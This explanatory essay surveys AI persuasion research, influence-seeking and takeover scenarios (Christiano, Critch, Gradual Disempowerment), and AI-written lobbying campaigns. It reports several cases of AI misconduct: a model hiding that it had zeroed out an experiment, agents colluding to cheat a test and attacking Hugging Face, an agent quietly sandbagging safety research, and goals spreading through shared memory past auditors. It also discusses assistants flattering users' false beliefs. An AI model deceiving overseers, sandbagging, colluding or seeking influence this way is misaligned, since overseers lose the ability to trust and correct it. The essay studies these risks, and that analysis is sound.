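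Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, although that would be about 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate and severe cases made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those on software development. In most cases involving reality distortion, the user came back for more agreement from an assistant that seldom invented anything but agreed with what the user already believed.

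A grade of "severe" describes what a conversation could do to someone, and its actual effect is often unknown. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of a distorted action, such as regret about a message they had sent, appeared in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because users who regret taking a chatbot's advice may not return to tell it.

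In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were also above average when the user had clearly come to believe something false, but well below average when the user had acted on the assistant's advice and regretted it. The proportion of worrying conversations in this sample rose between late 2024 and late 2025, which might reflect changes in the models, in who uses them or in who leaves ratings.

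Developers who train models to earn a thumbs-up could unintentionally make disempowering replies more common. The researchers tested one scoring model of the kind developers use in training, and found that choosing its highest-scored replies made little difference to the rate of disempowering ones. The incentive problem is real, but less severe than the user ratings alone suggest.

### The case that people are hard to fool

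In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are far less gullible than most writers on propaganda suppose. He reasons that if listeners had usually lost out by believing others, they would have stopped listening, and communication would have collapsed. People therefore evolved to compare new claims with what they already believe, to weigh arguments, and to consider whether a speaker is competent and means well. Mercier calls this open vigilance because it lets good arguments through and keeps bad ones out. He thinks that mass persuasion mostly fails, and that when propaganda seems to succeed, it is usually because people were already inclined to believe it.

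He also thinks that many strange beliefs have little effect on behaviour, since people often profess them to show which side they are on. *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), a forum post that otherwise warns about AI persuasion, makes similar points. It argues that few easy tricks should be left to discover, because our ancestors gained from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation. It adds that only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, and that the measured effects of propaganda on voting are mostly one or two percentage points.

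The experiments support much of this. AI persuades mainly by offering reasons and evidence, and it does much worse without them. It moved Americans by only a few points on Trump and Harris, about whom they already knew a lot, although the larger shift among Polish voters fits Mercier's case less well. People are also more careful about what they say in public. In the last of the conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues asked participants to draft social media posts. AI arguments for a theory had little effect on what people were willing to post, while arguments against it had a large effect. The success of debunking is harder to reconcile with the idea that people hold conspiracy beliefs mostly to show loyalty, because facts shouldn't do much to change beliefs held for that reason.

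Vigilance also depends on being able to check claims. People can think about each of three claims they hear over dinner, and hold it against the speaker if one turns out to be false, but they can't do much of either when they read 37 claims in 15 minutes. The experiments found that people did not detect the false claims.

The evolutionary argument is also mainly about short encounters with people whom the listener has no reason to trust. *Risks from AI persuasion* points out that influence from friends and partners is probably much stronger, and that until now personal attention has been too scarce to use on a large scale. It imagines an assistant that is reliably right about everyday matters, which its user can check. The user begins to trust it on matters they can't check, and eventually lets it summarize the news. This user isn't gullible, since a good record is what a vigilant person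 should look for.

### From a few points to a society that cannot reason

Moving someone 14 points in one conversation is very different from leaving a whole society unable to steer itself. One difference is exposure, since researchers paid people to talk to a persuasive AI, while a campaign may find it hard to get fifteen minutes of anyone's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues note that how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

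Repetition could matter even more. Suppose that a conversation moves someone 12 points and that 40% of any shift survives each month. If the effects simply added up, a person who had one such conversation every month would eventually be about 20 points from their original position after each conversation and 8 points from it just before the next. That could decide a close vote if everyone heard from the same side, but much of the effect might cancel out if two campaigns had equally good systems. Nobody knows whether the effects add up this way, because the experiments have mostly measured one conversation per issue.

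Even a large and lasting shift in opinion wouldn't show that people had lost the ability to reason. A person who changes their mind after reading 30 true claims and 7 false ones may understand the issue better than before. In the whimper story, people's judgements come to depend less and less on what is true or what they care about, and more on what someone has optimized them to think, and a change in average opinion can't show this on its own.

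Studies that follow people for a year or more would provide better evidence. Researchers could randomly assign participants assistants with different slants, then test how well the participants predict the results of policies and whether good evidence still changes their minds. Some participants should hear from rival persuaders, and some should have a capable assistant of their own, since the argument depends on whether persuasion outpaces the help people have in resisting it. Companies could also publish how often people discuss politics with AI, and whether those conversations replace reading a newspaper, talking to a friend, or nothing. If people with good assistants stayed as accurate as before under heavy persuasion, the premise would look much weaker.

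The conclusion also requires that people can't recover. Participants in the conspiracy experiments recovered in a few minutes, but the researchers knew which claims were false and arranged for another AI system to correct them. In Christiano's 2021 story, nobody except the machines could do that.

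## Influence-seeking systems and the meaning of "influence"

The experiments on AI persuasion test a premise of the whimper story. They are less relevant to Part II of Christiano's 2019 post, even though it is about influence-seeking systems, because Christiano means influence over money, institutions and armies. A system could gain a lot of that influence without changing anyone's mind.

### Why training could favour influence-seeking

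Christiano introduces the idea of influence-seeking in *What failure looks like* with examples from outside AI. Organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth all tend to expand their own influence. Patterns like these can come to dominate a large system unless something competes with or suppresses them.

Machine learning could produce such patterns by accident, because training selects policies (ways of choosing what to do) only by their scores. Suppose two policies for running a warehouse score equally well, so training could select either. One aims to run the warehouse well. The other aims to control as much as possible, and it runs the warehouse well because developers give more responsibility to systems with high scores.

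Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Many different goals would give a system a reason to seek influence, while the goal its developers intended is a much narrower target. But training works by small changes, so a system might learn roughly the right goal while it is still too unsophisticated to gain anything from seeking influence. Christiano doubts that this protection would last, because once a system is sophisticated enough, making it slightly more influence-seeking could raise its score as much as slightly improving its grasp of the goal. He thinks influence-seeking could very plausibly appear by default. He thinks it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time, even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

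One commenter on *What failure looks like* tested this reasoning against an AI system that picked up power-ups in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. The commenter argued that if seeking influence were a good strategy, the system should have raced properly so that its developers would trust it and leave it running. Christiano replied that he was mainly worried that influence-seeking would arise by chance somewhere in the process and that selection would then preserve it, rather than about systems that start with some goal and work out that influence would help.

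Kulveit, who later led the work on *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggested in the same thread that seeking influence may take more computation than just doing the task. In the warehouse example, the second policy has to plan its own expansion as well as the deliveries. Kulveit saw this as a reason for cautious optimism, because developers could partly suppress influence-seeking by penalizing computation.

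### Selecting for systems that seem nice

The obvious response, giving more responsibility to systems that seem nice and straightforward, makes seeming nice the best strategy for an influence-seeking system. A bank that promotes cashiers with clean records will promote the honest ones, but also any who are waiting for access to the vault before they steal. Christiano adds that a careless test could make things worse, because influence-seeking systems would aggressively game it.

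Good results can already hide bad behaviour. In one test by Anthropic, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced part of a training experiment with zeros, let the run appear successful and disclosed what it had done only when asked directly. Someone judging the model by the apparent result would have been satisfied, though the test doesn't show that the model was seeking influence.

Christiano compares attempts to suppress influence-seeking to immune systems. These attempts work only if the suppressor has an epistemic advantage, meaning that it can understand what a system is doing better than the system can hide it. If AI systems become more sophisticated than people, people will have to automate the suppression. And if they use machine learning to do it, the automated overseers will be subject to the same pressure towards influence-seeking.

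Anthropic relies on a version of this advantage today. Its August 2026 Risk Report argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, partly because they are bad at disguising their actions and at reasoning without leaving a trace. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi thinks this is probably true for now, but he notes that the evidence comes from evaluations, that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognize when it is being evaluated, and that many of the report's other claims depend on this one.

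People can also miss misbehaviour that no system is trying to hide. Anthropic did not learn that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests until it searched about 141,000 old transcripts. The search found three incidents and missed a fourth. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of them.

### The useful phase and the two endings

At first, influence-seeking systems gain influence mostly by being useful and looking harmless. They make money for their owners, give policy advice that seems reasonable so that more people consult them, and try to help people feel happy. They can do all of this without saying anything false. An adviser who is right for ten years will probably be given a lot of responsibility, whatever the adviser's motives.

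Occasionally something goes badly wrong, such as an automated company taking the money and disappearing, or a law enforcement system seizing resources to stop people from shutting it down. People broadly understand the danger but can't tell how large it is, and reducing it would be expensive. If they are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would shock them into doing more.

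In the first ending, automated systems fail in a cascade. People have come to depend on automation so heavily that they couldn't recover if many systems failed together. Influence-seeking systems then have more to gain from controlling what is left after a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack makes a few systems fail, the disruption pushes others outside the conditions they were trained for, and frightened people make things worse. People can usually rebuild after an ordinary disaster, but after this one they have to live alongside powerful systems that they can't get rid of.

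The AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned whether the systems would want a catastrophe. He argued that those with the most influence also have the most to lose, so they should police one another. The world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup at once, he noted, but that doesn't make simultaneous coups likely. Another commenter, Wei Dai, replied that a catastrophe might be a faster or surer way to gain influence than working within the rules, especially if people were about to take some of it back. He added that military commanders in China became warlords in the early twentieth century without much coordination. Ngo thought a great deal depended on how powerful each system was. Coordinating enough of them to overcome the others' opposition seemed difficult to him if each was as powerful as a company, but fairly easy if each was as powerful as a country. When he later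 reread the post, he found its description of the cascade too vague to tell what the systems would be doing, and he became less confident in the cascade.

The second ending is bloodless. As armies, police forces and government offices become automated, human control depends on more and more machinery. One day military leaders issue an order and find that it has no effect. They may panic and try to respond, but any response has to go through the same machinery. Christiano says similar revolutions are possible if influence-seeking systems operate legally, or by manipulation and deception. This ending is closer to gradual disempowerment than the cascade is, because leaders keep their formal authority while they gradually lose control. It still differs from the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, which doesn't need any AI system to seek power.

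### Changing minds and controlling armies

Dylan Matthews, who summarized the post for Vox, took "influence" to mean social influence. He wrote that a startup founder has to influence investors and engineers, and that someone who wants a law passed has to influence members of Congress. He concluded that machine learning would tend to produce programs that are extremely good at influencing people. In his version of the ending, machines that are great at persuasion survive the breakdown of society and keep giving advice.

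The researcher Carl Shulman objected to this in the comments on *What failure looks like*. The argument is about systems that tend to grow in power and numbers. Selection favours them just as it favours living things that survive and spread. These systems come into conflict with people when they would gain more by it, and the conflict can involve robot armies seizing control. Shulman thought Christiano's wording had misled readers into imagining a future without such armies.

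Christiano agreed that Vox had made this mistake. He said he included "controls the military" as a central example of influence. He thought he should probably change the word "influence", although he preferred it to "power" because it was more specific. He was reluctant to emphasize robot armies because he expected people to lose before an army could defeat a united humanity, and he didn't want unity to look like a solution. But he accepted that "lots of obvious destruction" understated the outcome. He expected a robot takeover to follow the whimper story, perhaps about a year after things went off the rails. The decline in Part I, which many readers take to be long and comfortable, may therefore be quite short.

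Each kind of influence can lead to the other. A system that persuades a minister may get control of a budget, which it can then use to pay for more persuasion. People can take away a system's social influence by ceasing to listen to it, but if the system runs the army's drones, it will still control them.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on AI alignment, disagreed that robot armies had to be important. She could easily imagine AI taking over mostly through persuasion and manipulation. In that scenario, machines would eliminate people only as an afterthought, once AI was in control and had built adequate replacements for human labour. People might even agree to their own deaths without understanding what they were agreeing to. Any fighting might be mostly between humans.

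### Taking persuasion out

The cascade could happen even if no AI system could persuade anyone of anything. Systems that run power grids, factories and warehouses would become indispensable by doing their jobs well, even if they never spoke to anyone. Good advice and pleasant company might make people depend on AI sooner, so communication speeds up this outcome but doesn't cause it.

The version in which an army ignores its orders needs even less communication, because automation removes the people a system would otherwise have to persuade. To use a human army against its own government, someone has to convince, pay or frighten many soldiers. If machines have replaced the soldiers, whoever controls the machines doesn't have to do this.

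In Kosoy's scenario, the takeover requires persuasion, at least until machines have replaced human labour. The bloodless revolution by manipulation also requires it. A legal takeover depends on persuasion only in part. A system could acquire companies through ordinary purchases, but it would probably need to convince some officials if the law stood in its way.

Part II as a whole therefore depends on concealment rather than persuasion. If developers could reliably see what a system was aiming for, they could reject influence-seeking systems during training, and neither ending would follow unless competition pushed developers to use those systems anyway. The patient cashier conceals a motive by doing the job well, without arguing with anybody. Fact-checkers and honest newspapers would do little against this. Better ways of examining AI systems would help more, as would keeping the ability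 to manage without AI.

### Values that spread between AI systems

Given Ngo's objection about coordination, the cascade may need a different channel, from one AI system to another. In May 2025, Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* described how such a channel could work. Many instances of a model may share a long-term memory. If one instance comes to dislike how the company treats AI systems, it could leave a note there that makes later instances care more about this. Those instances could then add their own notes, until a rare attitude becomes common and perhaps strong enough to motivate taking power. Long-term, influence-seeking values should spread especially well, because they give an instance a reason to pass them on.

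Tests before release could miss this, since the values might hardly exist yet. Proposed countermeasures include keeping memories readable by people, repeating alignment tests after release, giving some instances separate memories or none, and monitoring the model with a copy that doesn't share its memory. Redwood Research called the risk speculative and said nobody had seen a clear example.

A commenter on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* expected selection among written memories to be weaker and more benign than selection in training. The commenter thought that if training hadn't already produced power-seeking, these memories probably wouldn't either, and that sloppy work or cheating would spread first. The author replied that a deployed model has more reason to care about the future than a model in training, because its projects continue after the current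 task.

So far, events fit the commenter's prediction better. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on a cybersecurity test (Greenblatt 2026, summarizing an investigation by Redwood Research and the evaluation group METR). About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were trying to cheat on a test rather than take power, but they still damaged an outside company.

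A moral objection can spread among AI agents in the same way. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) describes an incident in which a Claude agent came to regard its assigned safety research as helping models evade monitoring. It stopped looking for new techniques, only refined old ones, and recorded this decision in a shared notebook. Later agents followed its example. The automated scores looked normal, and no person noticed for three days.

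By May 2026, Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* had described the spread of misalignment after a model's release as the most plausible near-term route to consistently hostile AI, though still quite unlikely with current models. Its one observed example of a trait spreading was the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. Of the company reports it examined, only Anthropic's on Claude Mythos explicitly discussed the risk.

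Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, tested the mechanism directly in 11 models and 20 simulated workplaces. They prompted one agent to have a harmful or unwanted goal that it couldn't yet act on, then gave its memory to a second agent with an ordinary prompt. In 58% of runs, the first agent recorded the goal and the second carried it out. This happened in 18% of runs when the prompt described only what the first agent valued, and in none when the prompt was neutral. The experiment shows that bad goals can spread once they exist, but not that they arise naturally.

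Its results also bear on Christiano's immune systems. An AI auditor that screened the notes cut the spread of plainly harmful goals from 48% of runs to 14%. It cut the spread of less obviously harmful goals only from 68% to 40%, because those notes could pass for ordinary workplace policies. When Das and colleagues removed the memory tool, agents left notes in files instead, and the goals still spread in 11% of runs. In a smaller test, some goals survived 100 unrelated sessions. Three of the most harmful ones faded, in one case after a later agent added a warning that the note was malicious.

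*Towards deployment-time misalignment continuation evals* (2026) points out that whatever spreads between agents has to pass through memories, files or messages that someone could inspect. This gives people an advantage they lack against motives formed inside a network during training. According to the post, however, companies are unlikely to monitor all of these channels, because doing so is extremely expensive and may conflict with privacy and security.

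## News, public relations and lobbying in the production web

Critch's production web could form without AI systems that seek power, unlike the scenario in Part II of Christiano's 2019 post. Competition between companies keeps the web going whatever the individual systems are trying to do. Critch published four versions of the story in 2021 and a fifth with Russell in 2023. People still lose control in the three versions that contain no automated news or publicity, so Critch has in effect already done part of the removal test.

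### How a process can keep going whoever takes part

A robust agent-agnostic process keeps going whoever carries out its steps, like the group walking to a restaurant. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch suggests that such a process probably has a control loop, some kind of feedback that keeps it on course, as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. In the production web, the loop is competitive pressure to produce. Faster ways of making things keep replacing slower ones, eventually including those that rely on people. Critch can therefore predict that companies will replace both managers and engineers without knowing which will go first.

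In the restaurant example, someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind, because the friend would otherwise drift back to the others. Critch similarly suspects that changing how companies compete might be easier than aligning them or shutting them down one by one. People would have to make that change by talking to one another and agreeing on rules. News that discouraged them from agreeing could therefore do great harm, even if it had no part in starting the process.

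### Five versions of the story

| Version | What is different | Automated news or publicity | What holds people back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Companies automate management first | None | Auditors can't follow the companies' dealings, and people depend on the companies |
| 1b | Companies automate engineering first | None | The same |
| 1c | Banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports | None | Countries with strict rules fall behind, and a shutdown would mean civil war |
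| 1d | Software organizations make deals by themselves, and everything happens within a year or two | Anonymous news sites | Free housing, gifts and good news, then dependence |
| 2023 | The software also makes managers look good | Publicity for managers | Dependence, and failure to agree on when to stop |

In version 1a, the companies stop using banks and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. The courts don't help either, because antitrust law looks for harm to consumers, and consumers are getting excellent goods at very low prices. People eventually learn "with collective certainty" that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, but by then they can't stop the companies.

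Governments in version 1c try harder to find out what is going on, and they make companies report what they spend and how it will benefit society. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies. Their economies boom, and stricter countries have to relax their own rules or lose importance. Some people ask their governments to shut the production web down, but the governments do nothing because they would have to fight the companies and everyone who depends on them to survive.

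None of these three versions includes automated media, so the conclusion doesn't depend on them. It may still depend on people's ignorance, though, because people always become certain of the danger after the companies have become indispensable. If an excellent newspaper had explained the danger in the first year of version 1a, when a shutdown would have been merely expensive, people might have stopped the process, provided they could agree to act together. The competition between countries in version 1c is a reason to doubt that they would have agreed, however good the newspaper was.

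Version 1d of the production web is the one with automated news. A company releases free software that negotiates in ordinary language, and developers use it to build organizations that make deals without human managers. Within about three months, one of these organizations is running anonymous news sites. It has become good at inferring private information, and it publishes true facts about companies in ways that make them more willing to do business with organizations like itself. Others copy the idea, and by day 150 the organizations have deals with almost every major company.

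They also become very popular. One of them builds free solar-powered homes, 10,000 a day at first and 100,000 a day by the end of the first year, and farms that feed people for free. House prices fall, so many homeowners get free cars, yachts or new houses to discourage them from calling for regulation. Other organizations help pay for the housing because it improves their image too. The news sites choose stories that make the new economy look good, and some religious leaders call it a miracle. Governments respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic, because everything seems to be going well.

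Without the leaks about companies, the takeover of the economy would probably only take longer, since the organizations would still be better at bargaining than anyone else. Removing the favourable news might matter even less, because families that have just received free houses would already know their lives were improving. But the gifts and the news both discourage opposition, so removing only one could make it look unimportant. If both were missing, governments might act in the first year, before the organizations start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories, and events in the story move so fast that a delay of a few months could be decisive.

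Even if all of this news is true, readers don't know who chose the articles or why, and a fact-checker who confirmed every article could still miss this problem.

Publicity plays a smaller role in the 2023 version, in *TASRA*. The management software recommends decisions that are more profitable and also bring managers good publicity and useful contacts. This gives managers a personal reason to adopt it, but removing the publicity would only slow adoption, because companies that keep human workers can't match their rivals' prices. Critch and Russell summarize the story in four steps. AI spreads while it is useful, competition transfers control from people to AI, people fail to agree on when to slow down or stop, and the web of companies ends up with no reason to protect people. Persuasion isn't one of the steps, although it could help explain why people fail to agree.

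The comparisons in *TASRA* make lobbying seem more important than the story does. People built the fossil fuel industry but now find it very hard to shut down or even regulate, partly because oil companies interfere with regulation in many places. Tobacco companies did the same for many years. Economic dependence on oil explains much of the difficulty, but no economy needs cigarettes, so political influence probably explains more of the delay in regulating tobacco. A third comparison, which doesn't involve influence on opinion, is to some ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up having to protect the trees.

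Critch and Russell also changed the ending so that people may still shut the production web down, though doing so would cause decades of economic disruption and possibly famine. People may instead go to war with the companies, or die out before they organize a defence. Because the outcome now depends on whether people can agree to act, anything that keeps them from agreeing matters more than it did in the 2021 version.

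A reviewer of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* objected that almost every version of the production web assumes a very efficient economy. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can rebel against changes they dislike. If the reviewer is right, public opinion has more influence than Critch allows. Customers who want to deal with human staff could keep a slow bank in business for years. An automated rival would then need publicity to win them over, whereas in Critch's account competition drives the change.

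### Why aligned companies would stop serving their owners

In the comments on Critch's post, Christiano agreed that competition would push companies to automate, trade with one another and produce as efficiently as they could. But he argued that a company aligned with its shareholders would do the same, and then use the proceeds as the shareholders wished. He asked at what point in Critch's story companies stop using the proceeds this way, and which system's decision causes the change. He also asked why aligned systems wouldn't work as hard to secure food and oxygen, if these were running out, as they do to supply the factories with electricity.

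Critch answered with the example of the company whose board asks its automated chief executive to consult it less often so that the company can keep up with its rivals. He treats alignment as a matter of degree, and small shortfalls can compound, just as multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives practically zero. Christiano replied that a system is a textbook case of misalignment if it keeps the board happy while drifting further from what the board really wants.

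Another commenter thought the disagreement might depend on how much work the consultations take. The system is only slightly misaligned to begin with if a few people can do the consultations in a couple of days, but badly misaligned if they take a large fraction of the human effort that went into training it. Either way, no one has to deceive the board, which has heard the warning and decided to go ahead.

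Shah, who reviewed the story for a newsletter, thought it relied on both a failure to align AI systems and a failure to coordinate. If people largely fixed either one, he thought, the story would no longer be very plausible. Critch agreed. Persuasion could contribute to both failures but isn't necessary for either.

Christiano also argued that competition was too weak to push human values aside. Suppose that wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income people reinvest, and that people save 99% on average, but one group saves 95% because it spends a little more on living well. Christiano estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the group's share of it would have fallen by about half. On these assumptions its share would fall by only about 31%, which helps his argument, because the group's wealth would grow by a factor of 10,000 to the power of 95/99, or about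 6,900. The economy would have to grow roughly 28 million-fold before the group lost half its share.

The outcome depends heavily on how much the group saves. Christiano put the global savings rate at the time at only 25%. If a group saved at that rate while the average was 99%, it would be about ten times richer after the same growth, but its share of the economy would fall to about a thousandth of what it was. The group would be disempowered in relative but not absolute terms. Christiano didn't think people would need to spend nearly that much, because keeping them safe and comfortable would cost very little compared with the size of such an economy. He added that taxes typically transfer far more from high savers to low savers than the 95% group would lose.

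### A subculture that dominates discourse

Critch accepted that supporting people would take few resources in the long run, but he thought that ignoring human values could give a large advantage early on. He asked Christiano to imagine two competing cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. A subculture that puts efficient business first develops within A, but too subtly for the leaders of A and B to meet and regulate it. The subculture "comes to dominate discourse and cultural narratives" and makes A more productive, perhaps by developing fully automated companies. By the time A threatens B, A's leaders have little power to suppress the subculture, and B allows a similar one to grow to keep up.

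In this reply, Critch uses discourse to explain why A, which wants to preserve human values, lets the subculture take over. If the subculture can persuade people, it can gain control of A before it is any more productive than the rest of A. Otherwise it has to outcompete everyone else, which Christiano doubts it could do. Persuasion matters much less between A and B. B gives way because A is becoming stronger, and would do so even if everyone in B found A's ideas repulsive.

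Discourse is therefore essential to one way a production web could start, but not to production webs in general. In versions 1a to 1c, companies automate because their rivals do, and nobody's values have to change first. Critch also uses "culture" broadly here, to include a group's goals, beliefs, abilities and ways of making decisions. Some of what he describes as the spread of a culture could simply be the spread of a profitable business practice.

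Christiano asked why a subculture that cared only about power would outcompete people who cared about human flourishing but still invested for the future. He argued that if the subculture won by using misaligned AI that others refused to use, the real problem would be alignment, and if it won by reinvesting everything, its advantage would be small. Critch replied that the easiest way for others to gain influence would often be to copy the subculture or invest in it, and that the subculture would have a reason to trick them into thinking it wouldn't take over. Deception could keep people investing, but it doesn't explain why the subculture was a good investment in the first place, which Christiano asked about next.

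Critch also expected systems that all valued production to cooperate more easily than people with complicated and conflicting values. Christiano asked for a concrete example and pointed out that if American widget makers shared their know-how freely with Chinese ones, they would lose out to American companies that charged for it. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both benefited, but companies that cared about people could make the same deal.

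Critch and Shulman didn't resolve this. Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would give up control of their technology until humanity died out this century, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power. Shulman separately objected that honest AI advisers would warn governments in time.

### Automated lobbying and news so far

In January 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out, the security expert Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders predicted in *AI and Political Lobbying* that AI would write huge numbers of comments to regulators and letters to newspapers. Automated comments were already familiar. In 2019, a Harvard student had submitted 1,001 of them to a government consultation on Medicaid as a test. Schneier and Sanders were more worried that AI would learn which legislators had the most leverage over a policy, then target them with messages,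 publicity and donations. They expected powerful institutions to benefit most, because lobbying would still take money and inside contacts.

The cases that journalists and campaigners have documented since then mostly involve mass comments. In June 2025, the board that regulates air pollution around Los Angeles considered rules that would have put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. Its staff estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. The board usually gets a handful of comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 opposing the rules, and it rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traced the comments to CiviClick, a company that sells what it calls an AI-powered advocacy platform. When the agency asked a small sample of the supposed senders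 about their messages, three of the five who replied said they knew nothing about any message.

It is unclear how much of this work AI did. CiviClick advertises AI help with writing individual letters, which look more like independent opinions than copies of a form letter would. Its chief executive said the campaign had contacted more than half a million people. Two of the five people who replied had really sent a comment, but five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 comments were fake.

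The effect on the vote is uncertain too. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reports that the board voted 7 to 4 to consider weaker rules, so two members changing sides would have reversed the result. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the comments had almost certainly influenced the board. But the board might well have rejected the rules without the emails. Floodlight also reports that members were worried about costs and the electricity grid. A federal prosecutor had threatened legal action, and the consultant behind the campaign said that almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules.

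Californian politicians have started to respond. According to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026), 22 state and local officials asked prosecutors to investigate this campaign and another aimed at air quality regulators. California already prohibited lobbyists and lobbying firms from faking public support or writing to officials in the name of invented people, according to CalMatters' *AB 1736* (2026). LegiScan's *CA AB1736* (2026) shows that the state has since amended these rules with a law on lobbyist employers, which passed both houses with no votes against it.

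Similar campaigns have appeared elsewhere. A Sierra Club official told the Los Angeles Times that CiviClick emails had supported a gas pipeline expansion in North Carolina. In September 2026, Techdirt's *Fake Consumer Group Using AI To Generate Fake Support For Paramount Merger* described the same tactic being used to support a $111 billion media merger.

The number of comments should have less effect on US federal agencies. As Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, the law doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive, and the substance of each distinct argument matters more legally. The number of comments published on the main federal website rose from about 46,000 a year in 2000–2007 to 279,000 in 2008–2015 and 1.52 million in 2016–2025, so the rise began long before language models could write convincing letters. AI could still cause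 trouble for agencies that look only at substance, because they can treat 20,000 copies of one letter as a single argument but have to examine 20,000 different letters to find out how many arguments there are.

The closest thing so far to the news sites in version 1d is probably The Wire by Acutus, an anonymous site that published 94 articles in less than four months. For *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston (2026) ran the articles through an AI detector, which rated 69% as entirely AI-written and another 28% as partly so. The site's code referred to an "AI interviewer". An apparently fictitious reporter called Michael Chen emailed an advocacy group that works on AI policy to ask for an interview, and a Harvard professor gave the site his views, believing that independent journalists ran it. Human editors seem to have done very little. They typically took 44 seconds to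 deal with all the problems that automated review had found in an article, and they published 42 articles that the software had marked as needing revision.

Unlike the sites in version 1d, this one seems to have served human clients. Johnston connects it to a public relations firm, Novus Public Affairs, and many of the site's articles supported causes of the firm's clients. He also suspects that a super PAC funded largely by OpenAI's president paid for the site, but the evidence is a chain of business relationships, which Futurism's *Pressing Matter* calls "not a smoking gun". According to the newsletter Obsolete, OpenAI says it is not affiliated with the super PAC and has given it no money.

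The site probably achieved very little. Only four posts on X linked to it, and the president of Novus had written or shared two of them. One article attacked the companies that manage prescription drug benefits, ten days before President Trump signed a law reforming them. But the drug industry's trade group, a Novus client, spent a record $38 million on lobbying in 2025 while pushing for that reform, so the law would almost certainly have passed without the article. By August 2026, the site had published nothing new since its exposure, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026).

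Such a site might have more influence than its number of human readers suggests. Johnston found that its operators had made it easy for AI models to read. They explicitly allowed AI companies' crawlers and included a file for models in which they described the site's reporting as independent. If a chatbot used articles like these to answer a question about a bill, they could influence someone who had never heard of the site. Johnston gives no evidence that this happened.

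## Why culture has served people, and how AI could change that

Critch treated a change of culture as one way a production web might start. Kulveit and colleagues give culture a much larger role and devote Section 3 of *Gradual Disempowerment* to how people could lose control of it. Culture here includes table manners and slang as well as religions and political movements.

The argument starts from the theory of cultural evolution, which treats culture somewhat as biologists treat living things. A cultural variant is an idea, practice, belief or value that can spread from one carrier to another. A variant such as a proverb has no goals, so variants "compete" only in the sense that some spread better than others and nobody has time for all of them.

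The argument can be broken down into seven steps, and they need different kinds of support:

| Step | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Cultural variants compete to spread, and the ones that spread best become common | Mostly conceptual |
| Until now, every variant has needed human carriers | Empirical, and hard to dispute |
| Variants that ruined their carriers tended to vanish with them | Empirical, with many exceptions |
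| People also steer culture on purpose, by teaching, criticizing and moderating | Empirical; the doubt is about how well this works |
| AI can replace people in making, passing on and selecting culture | Empirical; partly true already, partly a forecast |
| People will let it do so | Empirical; a forecast about adoption |
| Both of the old safeguards therefore weaken | Conceptual as to direction, empirical as to how much |

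### Two safeguards

Suppose half the households in a valley come to believe that boiling drinking water offends the spirits. They fall ill more often than their neighbours, and some die before teaching the belief to anyone. Others notice that the neighbours' children are healthier and start boiling their own water. The belief becomes rare without anyone campaigning against it, because it can survive only in people and it harms them.

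This is an example of what Kulveit and colleagues call implicit alignment.

The safeguard is real but crude. A habit that kills people at 70 has decades to spread first. A belief that makes a group good at conquering its neighbours can spread widely while the neighbours suffer. A cultural variant can spread as long as its carriers are alive and useful, even if they are unhappy. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson's 2025 review of the paper, says that cultural evolution has kept to the kinds of culture that leave people economically productive, and therefore alive. A culture of exhausting work and cruel punishments could meet that condition for centuries. The history of culture is therefore better evidence that cultures seldom wipe out their own members than that they give people what they want.

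People have also relied on explicit alignment, which means deliberately steering culture. Teachers choose which books children read, critics attack ideas they think are false or cruel, and moderators delete posts. These efforts are slow and often work against each other. They also require people to understand what they are steering. For example, a moderator who can't read a forum's language can't do much about what its members say.

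### What AI could take over

A printing press can copy a pamphlet much faster than scribes can, but somebody still has to write it, and other people have to read it and decide whether to pass it on. Recommendation algorithms already do much of the selecting, though until recently they selected mostly among things people had made. Language models can write pamphlets, choose among them and pass them on.

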